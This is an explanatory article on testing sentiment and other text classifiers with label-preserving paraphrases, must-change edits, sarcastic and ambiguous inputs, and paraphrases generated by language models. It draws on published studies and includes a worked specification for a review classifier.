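# Testing text classifiers with paraphrases, sarcasm and ambiguous inputs

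## What a paraphrase test is and where it comes from

A paraphrase test checks a text classifier, a system that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. The tester rewords a text in ways that should not change its label, runs the classifier on every version, and counts how often the label changes.

Suppose a shop uses a sentiment classifier to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and it labels this phone review positive: "The battery lasts two days, which is more than I expected." A reworded version, "The battery goes two days between charges, longer than I thought it would", also comes out positive. Another, "I expected less, but the battery lasts two days", comes out negative. The customer is equally pleased in all three, so the classifier must have responded to something besides the customer's opinion, perhaps the words "less" and "but".

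The original review is the seed input. The seed and its accepted rewordings form a paraphrase set. A rewording is a label-preserving paraphrase if its correct label matches the seed's. A label change, which many papers call a flip, occurs when the classifier gives two members of a set different labels.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Most classifiers compute numbers first and a label second. A neural model trained for sentiment produces one raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to 1:

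$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier assigns the label with the highest score. With only two labels, it labels a text positive when the positive score is above 0.5. That value is the decision boundary, and the distance between a text's score and the boundary is its margin. Suppose the three versions of the phone review score 0.81, 0.77 and 0.46. Their margins are 0.31, 0.27 and 0.04, and the last one is on the negative side. The last rewording lowered the score by 0.35 from the seed's 0.81. A review scoring 0.95 would have stayed positive after the same drop. Whether a rewording changes a label therefore depends on how far it moves the score and on the seed's margin.

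People choose where the boundary goes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) needed a neutral label from models that had learned only positive and negative, so in *Beyond Accuracy* they treated any positive score between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. That rule would shrink the seed review's margin from 0.31 to about 0.14 and change the third version's label from negative to neutral.

Other classifiers choose labels differently. A word-list tool such as VADER looks up the words of a text in a sentiment dictionary, adjusts for features such as negation, and compares the total with fixed thresholds to choose a label. A prompted language model writes the label as text, and unless its provider exposes the probabilities of the words it writes, the tester gets labels without margins.

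People often call the winning label's score "confidence," but it is only a partial guide to whether the label is correct. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) tested a sentiment model trained on tweets using 5,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses. The model was right 41.3% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 88.9% of the time otherwise.

### Why accuracy does not show dependence on wording

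Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test texts on which its label matches a human's. A test set normally contains each item in only one wording. The classifier labels the phone review correctly if the test set has the seed version and incorrectly if it has the "I expected less" version, but neither result shows that the other wording would have produced the opposite result. Collecting more reviews does not help, because each new review also comes in only one wording.

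Comparing a classifier's accuracy on a test set before and after paraphrasing can hide many changed answers. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence probably follows from another. On 1,126 examples, the model RoBERTa scored 83.83% with the original wording and 82.59% with the paraphrases, but it changed its answer on 7.99% of the examples. These percentages imply that 90 answers changed, 52 from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the number of correct answers fell by only 14.

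For this reason they counted changed predictions, including those where the original answer was wrong, reasoning that a model robust to paraphrase should repeat its mistakes too.

### The metamorphic relation

Comparing outputs with each other, instead of with a right answer, is an established technique in software testing. Testers call any means of telling whether an output is correct an oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the program returns a distance of 34 on a large network, nobody can easily confirm that 34 is the minimum. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back must have the same length, so the tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again. A different distance proves that the program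 has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the true distance.

The general form of such a rule is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test and the $x$'s are its inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation $R_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $R_o$. In the route example, $R_i$ is that the two requests have their endpoints swapped, and $R_o$ is that the distances are equal. In a paraphrase test, $R_i$ is that $x_2$ is a label-preserving paraphrase of $x_1$, and $R_o$ is that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$.

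A paraphrase test needs no human labels for the outputs because, if two texts have the same correct label and the classifier gives them different labels, at least one of its answers is wrong. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one answer is wrong. The test detects the error without showing which answer is wrong. Terragni (2026) emphasizes in *From Untestable to Testable* that once someone has defined the relation, it can be used for any number of automatically generated tests.

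Passing proves much less than failing. The relation is a necessary condition for correctness, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put it in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, but a classifier can satisfy it and still be wrong about both texts. A classifier that labelled every review positive would pass every paraphrase test. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, found something somewhat similar when they tested DistilBERT, a small neural classifier, on about 200 short reviews. Its label stayed the same every time they replaced words with synonyms and 96.5% of the time when they reordered words. But when they inserted a negation that should have reversed the sentiment, the label changed in only 28.5% of cases. Either the classifier was largely ignoring "not" or the templates often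 put it where it reversed nothing. In both cases, the perfect synonym score looks less impressive next to this result.

The procedure still requires human judgement, but of the inputs instead of the outputs, because somebody has to confirm that $R_i$ holds. Swapping the endpoints of a route preserves its length by definition, but rewording a sentence carries no such guarantee. When Cho and colleagues inspected reported violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults.

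### From 1998 to language-model paraphrases

Language researchers took about twenty years to adopt the technique under its own name. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onwards and found no paper before 2018 that explicitly stated metamorphic relations for a language system.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the rewording. Their program paraphrased a sentence by machine-translating it into Portuguese and French and back, and fed the paraphrases to the model under test until its output changed. It then generalised the successful edits into search-and-replace rules, and people discarded the rules that altered meaning. For a question-answering model, contracting "is" after a question word ("What is" to "What's") made 70 previously correct answers wrong, 1% of the total. Doubling the question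 mark at the end made 202 wrong, or 3%. For a sentiment model trained on film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of the correct predictions wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" made 4% wrong. The model's prediction for "It is a really good show to watch" changed from positive to negative when "is" became "was".

The sentiment model was fastText, which averages word representations and is far simpler than most classifiers now in use, so the percentages are out of date. They also come from rules chosen because they made the model fail, and they count only correct predictions that became wrong. The lasting finding was that a machine could produce such rewordings in bulk. In the same study, 26 people with graduate training in the field tried to write rules by hand that would make the sentiment model fail. Their rules changed 3.3% of its correct predictions to wrong ones, compared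 with 10.9% for the machine's rules after the same people had vetted them.

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues made the approach routine with CheckList, a method that borrows the practice of testing one capability at a time from software engineering. It includes an "invariance test", explicitly modelled on metamorphic testing, which applies an edit that should preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. Because the test compares predictions with each other, they could run it on unlabelled tweets about airlines. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment service failed 16.2% of the tests that swapped neutral words and 20.8% of those that swapped place names. These were small edits from templates and word lists, and nobody was yet rewriting whole sentences.

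In 2023, Verma and colleagues built the entailment test set PaRTE by generating paraphrases with a version of T5, an earlier Google language model, that had been trained for the task. They kept 1,350 of the 14,400 generated sentences, after discarding those too close to the original wording and asking crowd workers to judge grammar and meaning. They then read the examples themselves and removed 52 in which a faithful paraphrase had made the old entailment label doubtful. The five models they tested changed between 7.99% and 16.69% of their predictions when the text was paraphrased. GPT-3 was more accurate than the older model BERT but changed slightly more of its predictions, 10.12% against 9.50%.

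General-purpose language models have since taken over writing the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times, then gave all six wordings to 34 models. On average, a model changed its answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. A question counts towards that figure even if only one wording gets a different answer, so the figure will tend to be higher than a rate computed pair by pair, such as PaRTE's.

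Shroff did the same for sentiment, asking two small language models to rephrase the Yelp reviews while keeping their polarity and key points. The classifiers labeled between 11.5% and 17.7% of the paraphrases differently from the originals, depending on the classifier and the paraphrasing model. Accuracy rose in three of the four combinations, in one case from 82.2% to 88.0%. Shroff thinks the paraphrases removed quirks of style that confused a classifier trained on tweets. But the language models may have made lukewarm reviews more clearly positive or negative, and Shroff reports no check of the paraphrases that would rule this out.

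Comparing these rates with DistilBERT's near-perfect scores under synonym swaps does not show that one classifier is more stable than the other. Swapping in a word from a fixed list changes a text far less than rewriting a whole review does, and the texts and classifiers also differed. The rate of label changes depends on both the classifier and the source of the paraphrases.

### Rewording the instructions, and searching for damage

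In all of these tests, the tester rewords the text that the system has to classify. A prompted language model also receives instructions, such as to label a review as positive or negative, and a tester can reword those instead. Cho and colleagues treat the input as a pair, the text and the prompt, and paraphrase only the text, because the two outputs would not be comparable if the prompt changed. They regard prompt rewording as a separate topic.

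*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested the effect of rewording a model's instructions, which is a separate topic from rewording its inputs. A language model labelled work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, and the researchers then repeated the labelling of 1,000 tasks under three rewordings of its standing instructions. Agreement with the original labels was 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3%. The task descriptions stayed the same, so these figures don't measure how the labels would change if the descriptions were reworded. The difference matters in practice because a developer can keep using one prompt but can't control how thousands of customers phrase their reviews.

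Paraphrase testing can also be confused with adversarial testing, which looks for the rewording that does the most harm. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, separate such attacks from ordinary rewording in their survey of earlier work, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) likewise contrasts paraphrases that serve as probes with paraphrases built to expose weakness. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, describe a program that first estimates which words in the vocabulary are most likely to overturn a classifier's decisions, then tries the 50 strongest in every position of a sentence. On film reviews, it found a successful one-word substitution for 93.5% of the sentences it attacked. That figure is the share of sentences with at least one damaging edit among the many the program tried, not the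 share of rewordings that change the label.

Such a search also tends to produce invalid tests, because it keeps editing until the classifier's label changes, and altering the meaning is one of the easiest ways to change it. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined five well-known attacks on entailment models and used GPT-4, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%, to judge whether the correct label had stayed the same. For three of the attacks, it had changed in about 40% of cases. One attack's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6% when they counted only edits that kept the correct label and that an automatic detector missed. The detector had been trained on that same attack, which explains part of the fall, but the share of altered labels alone makes the original figure unreliable.

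The replacement rules that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018 belong partly to this adversarial tradition. Their program kept only edits that changed the model's prediction, although people then checked whether the results preserved the original meaning. To estimate how often ordinary rewording changes a label, a tester has to choose the paraphrases before running the classifier and count all of them, including those that leave the label unchanged.

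## Deciding which rewordings should leave the label unchanged

A tester has to decide what paraphrases must preserve before writing them. Requiring the same meaning would exclude some rewordings that should leave the label unchanged and allow some that should change it.

Requiring a rewording to mean exactly the same thing as the original is too strict, because few do. "The battery goes two days between charges" is not quite equivalent to "The battery lasts two days", since people often charge a phone before it is empty, but the difference doesn't matter when sorting reviews into positive and negative.

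The ordinary definition of a paraphrase, a rewording that keeps the meaning, is too loose for testing sentiment classifiers because two texts can report the same facts with different feelings. In *Emotion and Sentiment Guided Paraphrasing*, Xie and Agrawal (2023) trained models to rewrite a text so that its emotion becomes stronger or weaker while its meaning stays the same. One use they suggest is calming arguments online. The outputs are meant to be good paraphrases by that definition, yet a sentiment classifier could be right to label them differently from the originals.

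### Preserving the label

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) used a looser requirement than equivalence when they collected paraphrases for *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, which measures how consistently models reason. In one task, a model reads a situation, a guess about it and a new piece of information, and decides whether the information makes the guess more or less likely. In one example, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, the guess is that he is smiling, and the new information is "The man got a discount." They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase. It adds an amount and a coupon, so it isn't equivalent, but it makes the guess more likely for the same reason.

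They call $x'$ a label-preserving paraphrase of $x$ if it meets three conditions:

1. The correct label for the task is the same for both texts.
2. $x'$ does not contradict any of the surrounding context.
3. $x'$ remains consistent with the situation that $x$ describes.

The first condition is not enough on its own. "The man won the lottery" also makes a smile more likely, but it describes a different event, and a model could reasonably handle it differently. Similarly, "I love the camera" has the same label as the phone review about battery life but is not a rewording of it.

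People can apply this rule fairly uniformly. When four people judged 100 of the paraphrases, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Srikanth and colleagues also tried confirming equivalence with entailment models, but found that too strict. Language models can disagree much more. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two of them judged edits meant to change one feature of a text and keep its label, and their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. One accepted 88% to 97% of the placebo edits. The other accepted only 44% to 72%, often rejecting synonym swaps for changing the label or making the text less fluent.

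Whether a rewording preserves the label also depends on the set of labels. Changing "a good phone" to "a superb phone" leaves a positive label unchanged, but it may raise a star rating from four to five. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) criticises systems that treat paraphrase as a yes-or-no matter and ignore the individual changes between two texts. Testers have the same reason to list the permitted kinds of change instead of just asking for paraphrases.

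### Do equivalent texts have the same sentiment?

In *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021) assumed that texts with the same meaning should have the same sentiment, which they describe as a consensus among researchers. They tested six tools: the word list SentiWordNet, two tools that add grammatical rules to a word list (VADER and SenticNet), and three neural networks older than today's language models. The texts were film reviews, Amazon reviews, financial headlines, and tweets about airlines and a political debate.

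A program generated two to ten paraphrases of each text. It got about 20% of cases wrong, so the researchers used a numerical model of word meaning to discard paraphrases whose words were too distant in meaning from those of the original. This left 92,995 texts in 34,760 sets. VADER gave conflicting labels in 8.5% of the sets, SentiWordNet in 26.6%, SenticNet in 33.6%, and the neural networks in 40% to 44.8%.

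Every conflict counts as a tool error in these figures, but some may be correct responses to rewordings that changed the sentiment, because the filter compared words and did not check sentiment. Human labels also sometimes differed between equivalent texts. In the film reviews, two copies of a sentence about the documentary *The Cockettes* differed only in capitals and punctuation, yet one had a human score of 0.625 (positive) and the other 0.375 (negative).

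The premise looks even weaker in the example Mammar Kouadri and colleagues use to introduce the problem. They collected eight tweets about US restrictions on Chinese technology and sorted them into sets of equivalent texts. One set includes "China urges end to United States crackdown on Huawei", "China slams United States over unreasonable crackdown on Huawei", and a third version that uses "urges" but calls the crackdown "unjustifiable". The human label for all three is negative.

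SentiWordNet labelled the "urges end to" version positive and the other two negative, which counts as an inconsistency. The positive label is hard to defend. But a tool that labelled that version neutral and the other two negative would also count as inconsistent, even though those labels would be reasonable. Urging an end to something is a request, while slamming somebody is an attack, and "unreasonable" adds a judgement that the "urges end to" version lacks.

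### What the label describes

Whether the two headlines should share a label depends on what the classifier is supposed to measure.

| What the label describes | "urges end to" | "slams ... over unreasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| The headline writer's attitude | Neutral: the writer reports a demand | Neutral, if "unreasonable" is China's view and not the writer's |
| The event | Negative: two countries are in a dispute | Negative: it is the same dispute |
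| China's attitude to the crackdown | Negative | Negative |
| The tone of the wording | Neutral or mildly negative | Negative |

The pair is a valid paraphrase test for every row except tone. The definition also determines which answers are correct. VADER labelled all three Huawei texts neutral, which is wrong according to the human labels but right if the task is to identify the headline writer's attitude.

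Human annotators have the same difficulty when nobody settles the definition. Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013), in *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, had people label 1,592 quotations from news articles, and at first the annotators agreed less than half the time. Agreement rose to 60% when they had to label only the sentiment towards the person or thing discussed and ignore whether the news itself was good or bad. It reached 81% once they also had to avoid interpreting the quotation or using background knowledge. Some of that gain may have come from making "no sentiment" the easy answer, since two thirds of the quotations they agreed on got that label.

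Definitions can also settle whose opinion the label describes. The guidelines for Croatian headlines in *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024) base the label on the attitude of whoever makes the statement, either the headline writer or someone quoted. The person making the statement usually gets a neutral label. Under these rules, both Huawei headlines would normally be neutral towards China, while "slams" would be negative towards the United States.

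Product reviews are easier to label than news articles because they usually have one author and one main target. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) found that news mostly conveys sentiment indirectly, by describing what people do, whereas reviews more often praise or criticise a product's features. But a review that says "Great phone, shame about the courier" has two targets, and its label depends on whether the shop wants to know about its phones or its deliveries.

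### Edits that should change the label

Even with a good definition, paraphrase tests alone cannot catch a classifier that calls every review positive. VADER has a milder version of this problem. It consistently labelled all eight example tweets neutral, but people had labelled five of them negative and three positive. On the full benchmark, VADER had the fewest conflicts of the six tools but an average accuracy of only 49.4%. One of the neural networks was more accurate, at 62.7%, even though it gave conflicting labels in 40% of the sets.

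The remedy is to add a must-change test, in which the tester makes a small edit that should change the label. For example, replacing "more" with "less" turns the phone review into "The battery lasts two days, which is less than I expected." If a classifier gives both versions the same label, at least one of its answers is wrong. With three labels, the tester should also write down the expected new label, because a change from positive to neutral would still be a mistake here.

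*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same pairing for models that give a score $s(I,c)$ for how well a caption $c$ fits an image $I$. For a paraphrased caption $c'$, the average of $|s(I,c) - s(I,c')|$ should be close to zero. For a caption $c^{\dagger}$ with the wrong object, colour or number, the average of $s(I,c) - s(I,c^{\dagger})$ should be large. A model that gave every caption the same score would be perfectly stable but have no sensitivity to these errors, since both averages would be zero.

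A system can also respond too little to some changes and too much to others, as *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found in tests of three automatic essay scorers.

Edits meant to change the label should be small, or they make the test too easy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt for a minimal edit that reverses a review's sentiment. In the prompt's example, the original sentence is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and the edited version replaces every judgement, calling the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". A classifier could miss two of the three changes and still label the edited version correctly.

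Language models may also change details unrelated to sentiment. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), GPT-4 reversed the sentiment of messages that often mixed languages, and it frequently replaced local shorthand with English or standard Swahili. A classifier could therefore be responding to the change of language rather than the change of sentiment. People rated the naturalness of the edited messages at 0.68, while a language model judge rated it at 0.97. Turning positive messages negative was harder than the reverse.

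### Fixing one failure can worsen the other

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the correct one has changed. They suspected that training a model to be less fickle would make it more obstinate.

To find out, they trained BERT and RoBERTa on entailment while randomly replacing words with near-synonyms. They then ran two attacks. The first searched for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer, and the second searched for a single antonym swap that left it unchanged. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10%, but the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's rates moved the same way, from 37% to 11% and from 57% to 63%. The pattern also appeared when the models judged whether two Quora questions were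 duplicates. In one case, a normally trained BERT judged a question about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems to be a duplicate of one about their main difference, with 97.6% confidence.

Their explanation is that synonym training teaches a model to give similar texts the same label, but the model does not measure similarity the way people do. Replacing one word with its antonym can change a text less, by the model's measure, than replacing several words with synonyms. A model that learns to ignore small changes will then ignore some that should change the label.

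They also tried training on both kinds of edit. Their method makes the model's internal representation of a text more like that of its synonym version and less like that of its antonym version. On entailment, the better of two variants cut the antonym attack's success rate against RoBERTa to 33% and the synonym attack's to 28%. Both rates were lower than with ordinary training, but the method lost most of the protection against the synonym attack that synonym training had provided.

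The trade-off did not appear in every test. Adding or removing "not", instead of using antonyms, produced it for duplicate questions but had no significant effect for entailment. A different synonym-based training method left RoBERTa's antonym rate on entailment almost unchanged, at 57%. Some antonym swaps also don't change the correct answer, which makes the models look more obstinate than they are. The experiments give a reason to check a sentiment classifier for both failures, but they don't establish how large the trade-off would be, because both tasks involve pairs of sentences.

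### Testing both kinds of edit together

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of test and had people decide which kind each edit belonged to. GPT-4o made 17 types of small edit, including synonym swaps, passive constructions, casual style and negation. For sentiment, the researchers applied each type to about 100 sentences from film reviews. Paid annotators checked that the edits were correct and fluent, and annotators then labelled the edited sentences without seeing the original labels. The researchers dropped sentences that the annotators considered neutral.

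Negation changed the sentiment label in only 53% of the sentences. Some negations were weak, such as "seldom", and others were double, such as "not unafraid". A tester who assumed that every negation reverses the sentiment would have given almost half of these sentences the wrong expected label.

Otmakhova and colleagues count a failure whenever a model is right about one version of a sentence and wrong about the other:

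$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited version. A classifier that always answered "positive" would score a perfect 0 on edits that keep the label, but about 53 on negation. GPT-5 scored 1 on edits that replaced a word or phrase with a related one, 3 on casual style, 11 on edits that added a word expressing a judgement, and 16.7 on negation. BERT scored 6, 9, 19 and 22.9, in the same order.

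With about 100 sentences per test, the confidence interval for GPT-5's negation score runs from 10.5 to 25.4. The difference between negation and word replacement is therefore clear, but GPT-5's advantage over BERT on negation is not. The score also misses pairs where a model is wrong both times, so it should be used alongside accuracy.

### A specification for a review classifier

The following specification is for the shop's classifier, now with three labels. The tester writes it before generating any paraphrases.

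The label describes the reviewer's overall attitude to the product, as a reader would understand it from the review alone:

- Positive: the reviewer is satisfied on balance.
- Negative: the reviewer is dissatisfied on balance.
- Neutral: the reviewer expresses no attitude, or praise and complaints balance out.

Sarcastic reviews get the label of their intended meaning. Opinions about the seller or delivery do not affect the label, and neither do differences in strength between opinions that fall under the same label.

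| Allowed edits | Forbidden edits |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym of similar strength | Strengthen or weaken an opinion, such as "good" to "fine", which could move it to neutral |
| Recast a comparison, such as "more than I expected" to "I expected less, but" | Reverse an opinion, for example by adding "not" |
| Reorder clauses, or make the style more formal or casual | Add or remove an opinion, or direct it at something else |
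| Add a minor detail that fits the situation, such as "on my commute" | Add a detail that counts for or against the product, such as "with the screen dimmed" |
| Change the wording of a joke or an unclear remark | Turn sarcasm into a plain statement, or settle an ambiguity |

Each must-change edit has an original label and an expected new label. People label both versions separately, without seeing the expected answers, and the tester drops pairs where their labels differ from the expected ones.

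| Original review | Edited review | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts two days, which is more than I expected. | The battery lasts two days, which is less than I expected. | Positive to negative |
| I would not buy this phone again. | I would buy this phone again. | Negative to positive |
| I bought this phone in March. | I regret buying this phone in March. | Neutral to negative |
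| The camera is excellent and the speakers are superb. | The camera is excellent but the speakers are terrible. | Positive to neutral |

The seed inputs come from four groups. If a review belongs to more than one, the tester records every group that applies.

| Group | How to choose the reviews | Additional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Readers agree on the label and see no sarcasm, as with the battery review | Use these to estimate how often ordinary rewording changes a label |
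| Sarcastic | The intended meaning differs from the literal one: "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch." | Keep the sarcasm in every paraphrase |
| Ambiguous | Readers dispute the label: "Well, it's certainly a phone." | Keep the ambiguity, and make no must-change edits, because there is no agreed label to start from |
| Borderline | The classifier's score is close to a decision boundary | Choose these from the seeds' scores before paraphrasing, and choose again for each classifier |

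The tester reports results for each group separately. Sarcastic, ambiguous and borderline reviews are stress cases, so a rate that combined them with plain reviews would depend mainly on how many hard reviews the tester happened to include.

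## Generating paraphrases with a language model

Once the specification is ready, a language model can write the paraphrases quickly. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) ran a mid-sized open model on one desktop graphics card and generated a paraphrase about every 0.27 seconds. At that speed, five paraphrases each of 1,000 reviews would take about 23 minutes. Getting paraphrases that meet the specification is harder, because language models tend to change tone and style as they rewrite.

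### The instruction

The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is an instruction a tester could give the generator for the shop's reviews.

| Instruction | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the customer review below in five different ways. | A different number of paraphrases for each review |
| Keep the reviewer's opinion of the product exactly as favourable or unfavourable as it is now. | "Good" becoming "superb" or "fine" |
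| Keep every opinion, reason and fact, and do not add any. | Missing complaints and invented praise |
| Keep words that limit a claim, such as "mostly" or "I think". | "Mostly works" becoming "works" |
| If the review is sarcastic or unclear, leave it sarcastic or unclear. | An explained joke or a settled ambiguity |
| Keep swearing, exclamation marks and other signs of strong feeling. | A furious customer becoming a polite one |
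| Change the sentence structure as well as the words, and make the versions differ from each other. | Near-copies |
| Treat the review only as text to rewrite, even if it contains a question or a request. | A reply to the customer |
| If you cannot follow all of these rules, write NO PARAPHRASE. | Forced or unfaithful rewordings |
| Number the paraphrases and write nothing else. | Comments that end up in the test data |

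Researchers have used similar rules for other purposes. *TATRA* (2026) instructs the generator to preserve the "original sentiment intensity" of film reviews and names five levels, from terrible to great. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) rules out added information, missing information and interpretive language that the original does not imply. Lunardi and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations. That rule is less suitable for reviews, because customers often write phrases like "not bad", and a test without them would miss a common source of errors.

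The instruction leaves out the review's label because telling the generator to keep a positive review positive could make the paraphrase more obviously positive, and therefore easier to classify.

The content of the instruction matters more than its exact wording. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) compared three instructions and kept only rewrites that passed automatic checks of meaning, sentiment and grammatical structure. Depending on the instruction, 47% to 72% of the rewrites passed with a GPT model and 38% to 68% with a Qwen model. When Frank and Afli instead tried four wordings of essentially the same request, the average score of the system they were testing varied by less than one point out of 100.

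A language model may change the meaning of a passage even when instructed to preserve it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) used the language model Gemma 4 to rewrite 80 passages, with instructions to keep every factual claim and qualification. Each passage contained one deliberately altered sentence, which the model had to copy exactly. A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible shift in meaning outside that sentence in 20 of them.

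### Open requests and controlled changes

An instruction like the one above lets the generator change words, grammar and order all at once, but a tester can instead ask for one kind of change at a time. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this called AUGMENT. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reworded 120 short scenarios from BBQ, a set of questions that tests language models for stereotypes. Each model could return up to five paraphrases per scenario for each of five kinds of change. People then accepted a paraphrase only if it followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

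| Change | Example | Accepted, GPT-4o | Accepted, DeepSeek-V3 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "Results of" to "Results for" | 84.9% | 65.2% | Unnatural (GPT-4o); other words changed too (DeepSeek) |
| Synonyms | "bought" to "acquired" | 84.3% | 71.0% | Unnatural, closely followed by altered meaning |
| Active to passive | "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat" | 76.3% | 74.4% | Instruction not followed (GPT-4o); unnatural (DeepSeek) |
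| Formal style | "I got your email" to "I have received your email" | 91.9% | 88.7% | Instruction not followed |
| African American English | "They are walking" to "They walking" | 63.6% | 80.3% | Instruction not followed |

Some of the faults are easy to see. One preposition swap turned "the family with young kids" into "the family for young kids", and a synonym swap turned an interview with an engineering candidate into "discussing with an engineering hopeful". When GPT-4o changed the voice of longer scenarios, it often omitted large parts.

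Judging by the acceptance rates and the recorded faults, annotators rejected about 7% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek's for altering the meaning. The figure was below 4% for every other kind of change. These are probably underestimates, because the annotators recorded only one fault per paraphrase and gave priority to failures to follow the instruction.

*Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) reports far better quality from older models. The researchers checked half of their paraphrases by hand, including many of film and Yelp reviews, and found none that changed the meaning or the label. They didn't judge whether the paraphrases sounded natural or followed a detailed instruction, but that doesn't explain the difference in altered meanings. The texts differed, and the two groups may also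 have used different standards for what counts as an altered meaning.

A tester of sentiment classifiers would need to adapt AUGMENT's instructions, because some of their examples change the sentiment. The example of a synonym swap turns "Chris is slim" into "Chris is skinny", which is less flattering, and the example of formal style turns "love" into "enjoy", which is weaker. These shifts matter little when the task is to answer questions about a scenario, but both break the rules for the shop's reviews.

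Controlled changes help to show what a system is sensitive to. When Chataigner and colleagues gave the paraphrases to nine other models, changes of voice had the largest effect on the bias scores of some, while synonyms had more effect on others. An open rewrite would have mixed these effects together. But customers don't vary their reviews one grammatical feature at a time, so open requests are better for estimating how often ordinary rewording changes a label.

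Chataigner and colleagues put the original scenario back into the test when none of its paraphrases passed their automatic filters, which kept their benchmark the same size. In a test that counts label changes, however, each restored original would count as a paraphrase that left the label unchanged, making the measured rate of change too low. The tester should leave these gaps unfilled and report how many there are.

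### How many paraphrases, and how varied

Cegin and colleagues used the plain request "Paraphrase this text or sentence 5 times" and found no duplicates among the five paraphrases. They also tried three methods that researchers had used to get more varied paraphrases from human workers. Listing words to avoid increased the vocabulary in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only by about 2% for the two sets of reviews, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Showing the generator unusual paraphrases as examples, or having it paraphrase them, increased the vocabulary in only about a third of the combinations.

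The models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, but there is little reason to ban words again when generating paraphrases for sentiment tests. A generator that can't use "good" has to choose a word like "great" or "decent", and either could change the strength of the opinion.

More paraphrases per seed will reveal more label changes. Lunardi and colleagues counted how many different answers a model gave to a question as they added paraphrases one by one, up to five. The share of questions with only one answer fell at each step, and reversing the order of the paraphrases gave nearly the same result. They took this pattern as evidence that the paraphrases had kept their meaning. This is weak evidence, because adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, and a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning would also increase it.

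The number of paraphrases per seed can greatly affect how many seeds show a label change. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, 5% of seeds would show a change with one paraphrase each, 23% with five, and 40% with ten. Real label changes are probably concentrated in seeds with small margins, so the increase would be slower, but the tester should still use the same number of paraphrases for every seed. Five is a reasonable choice for the shop. Beyond that, the tester usually learns more from new reviews than from more paraphrases of the same ones.

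Variety also depends on the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a raw score $z_k$ and applies softmax, as a classifier does with labels. The model first divides each score by the temperature $T$, so the input to softmax is $z_k/T$. Suppose "good" has a raw score 2 points higher than "decent". At a temperature of 1, the model is about 7 times as likely to write "good". At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 2 about 2.7 times. At 0, the model always picks the word with the highest score. Higher temperatures therefore produce more variety, but also more words that don't quite fit.

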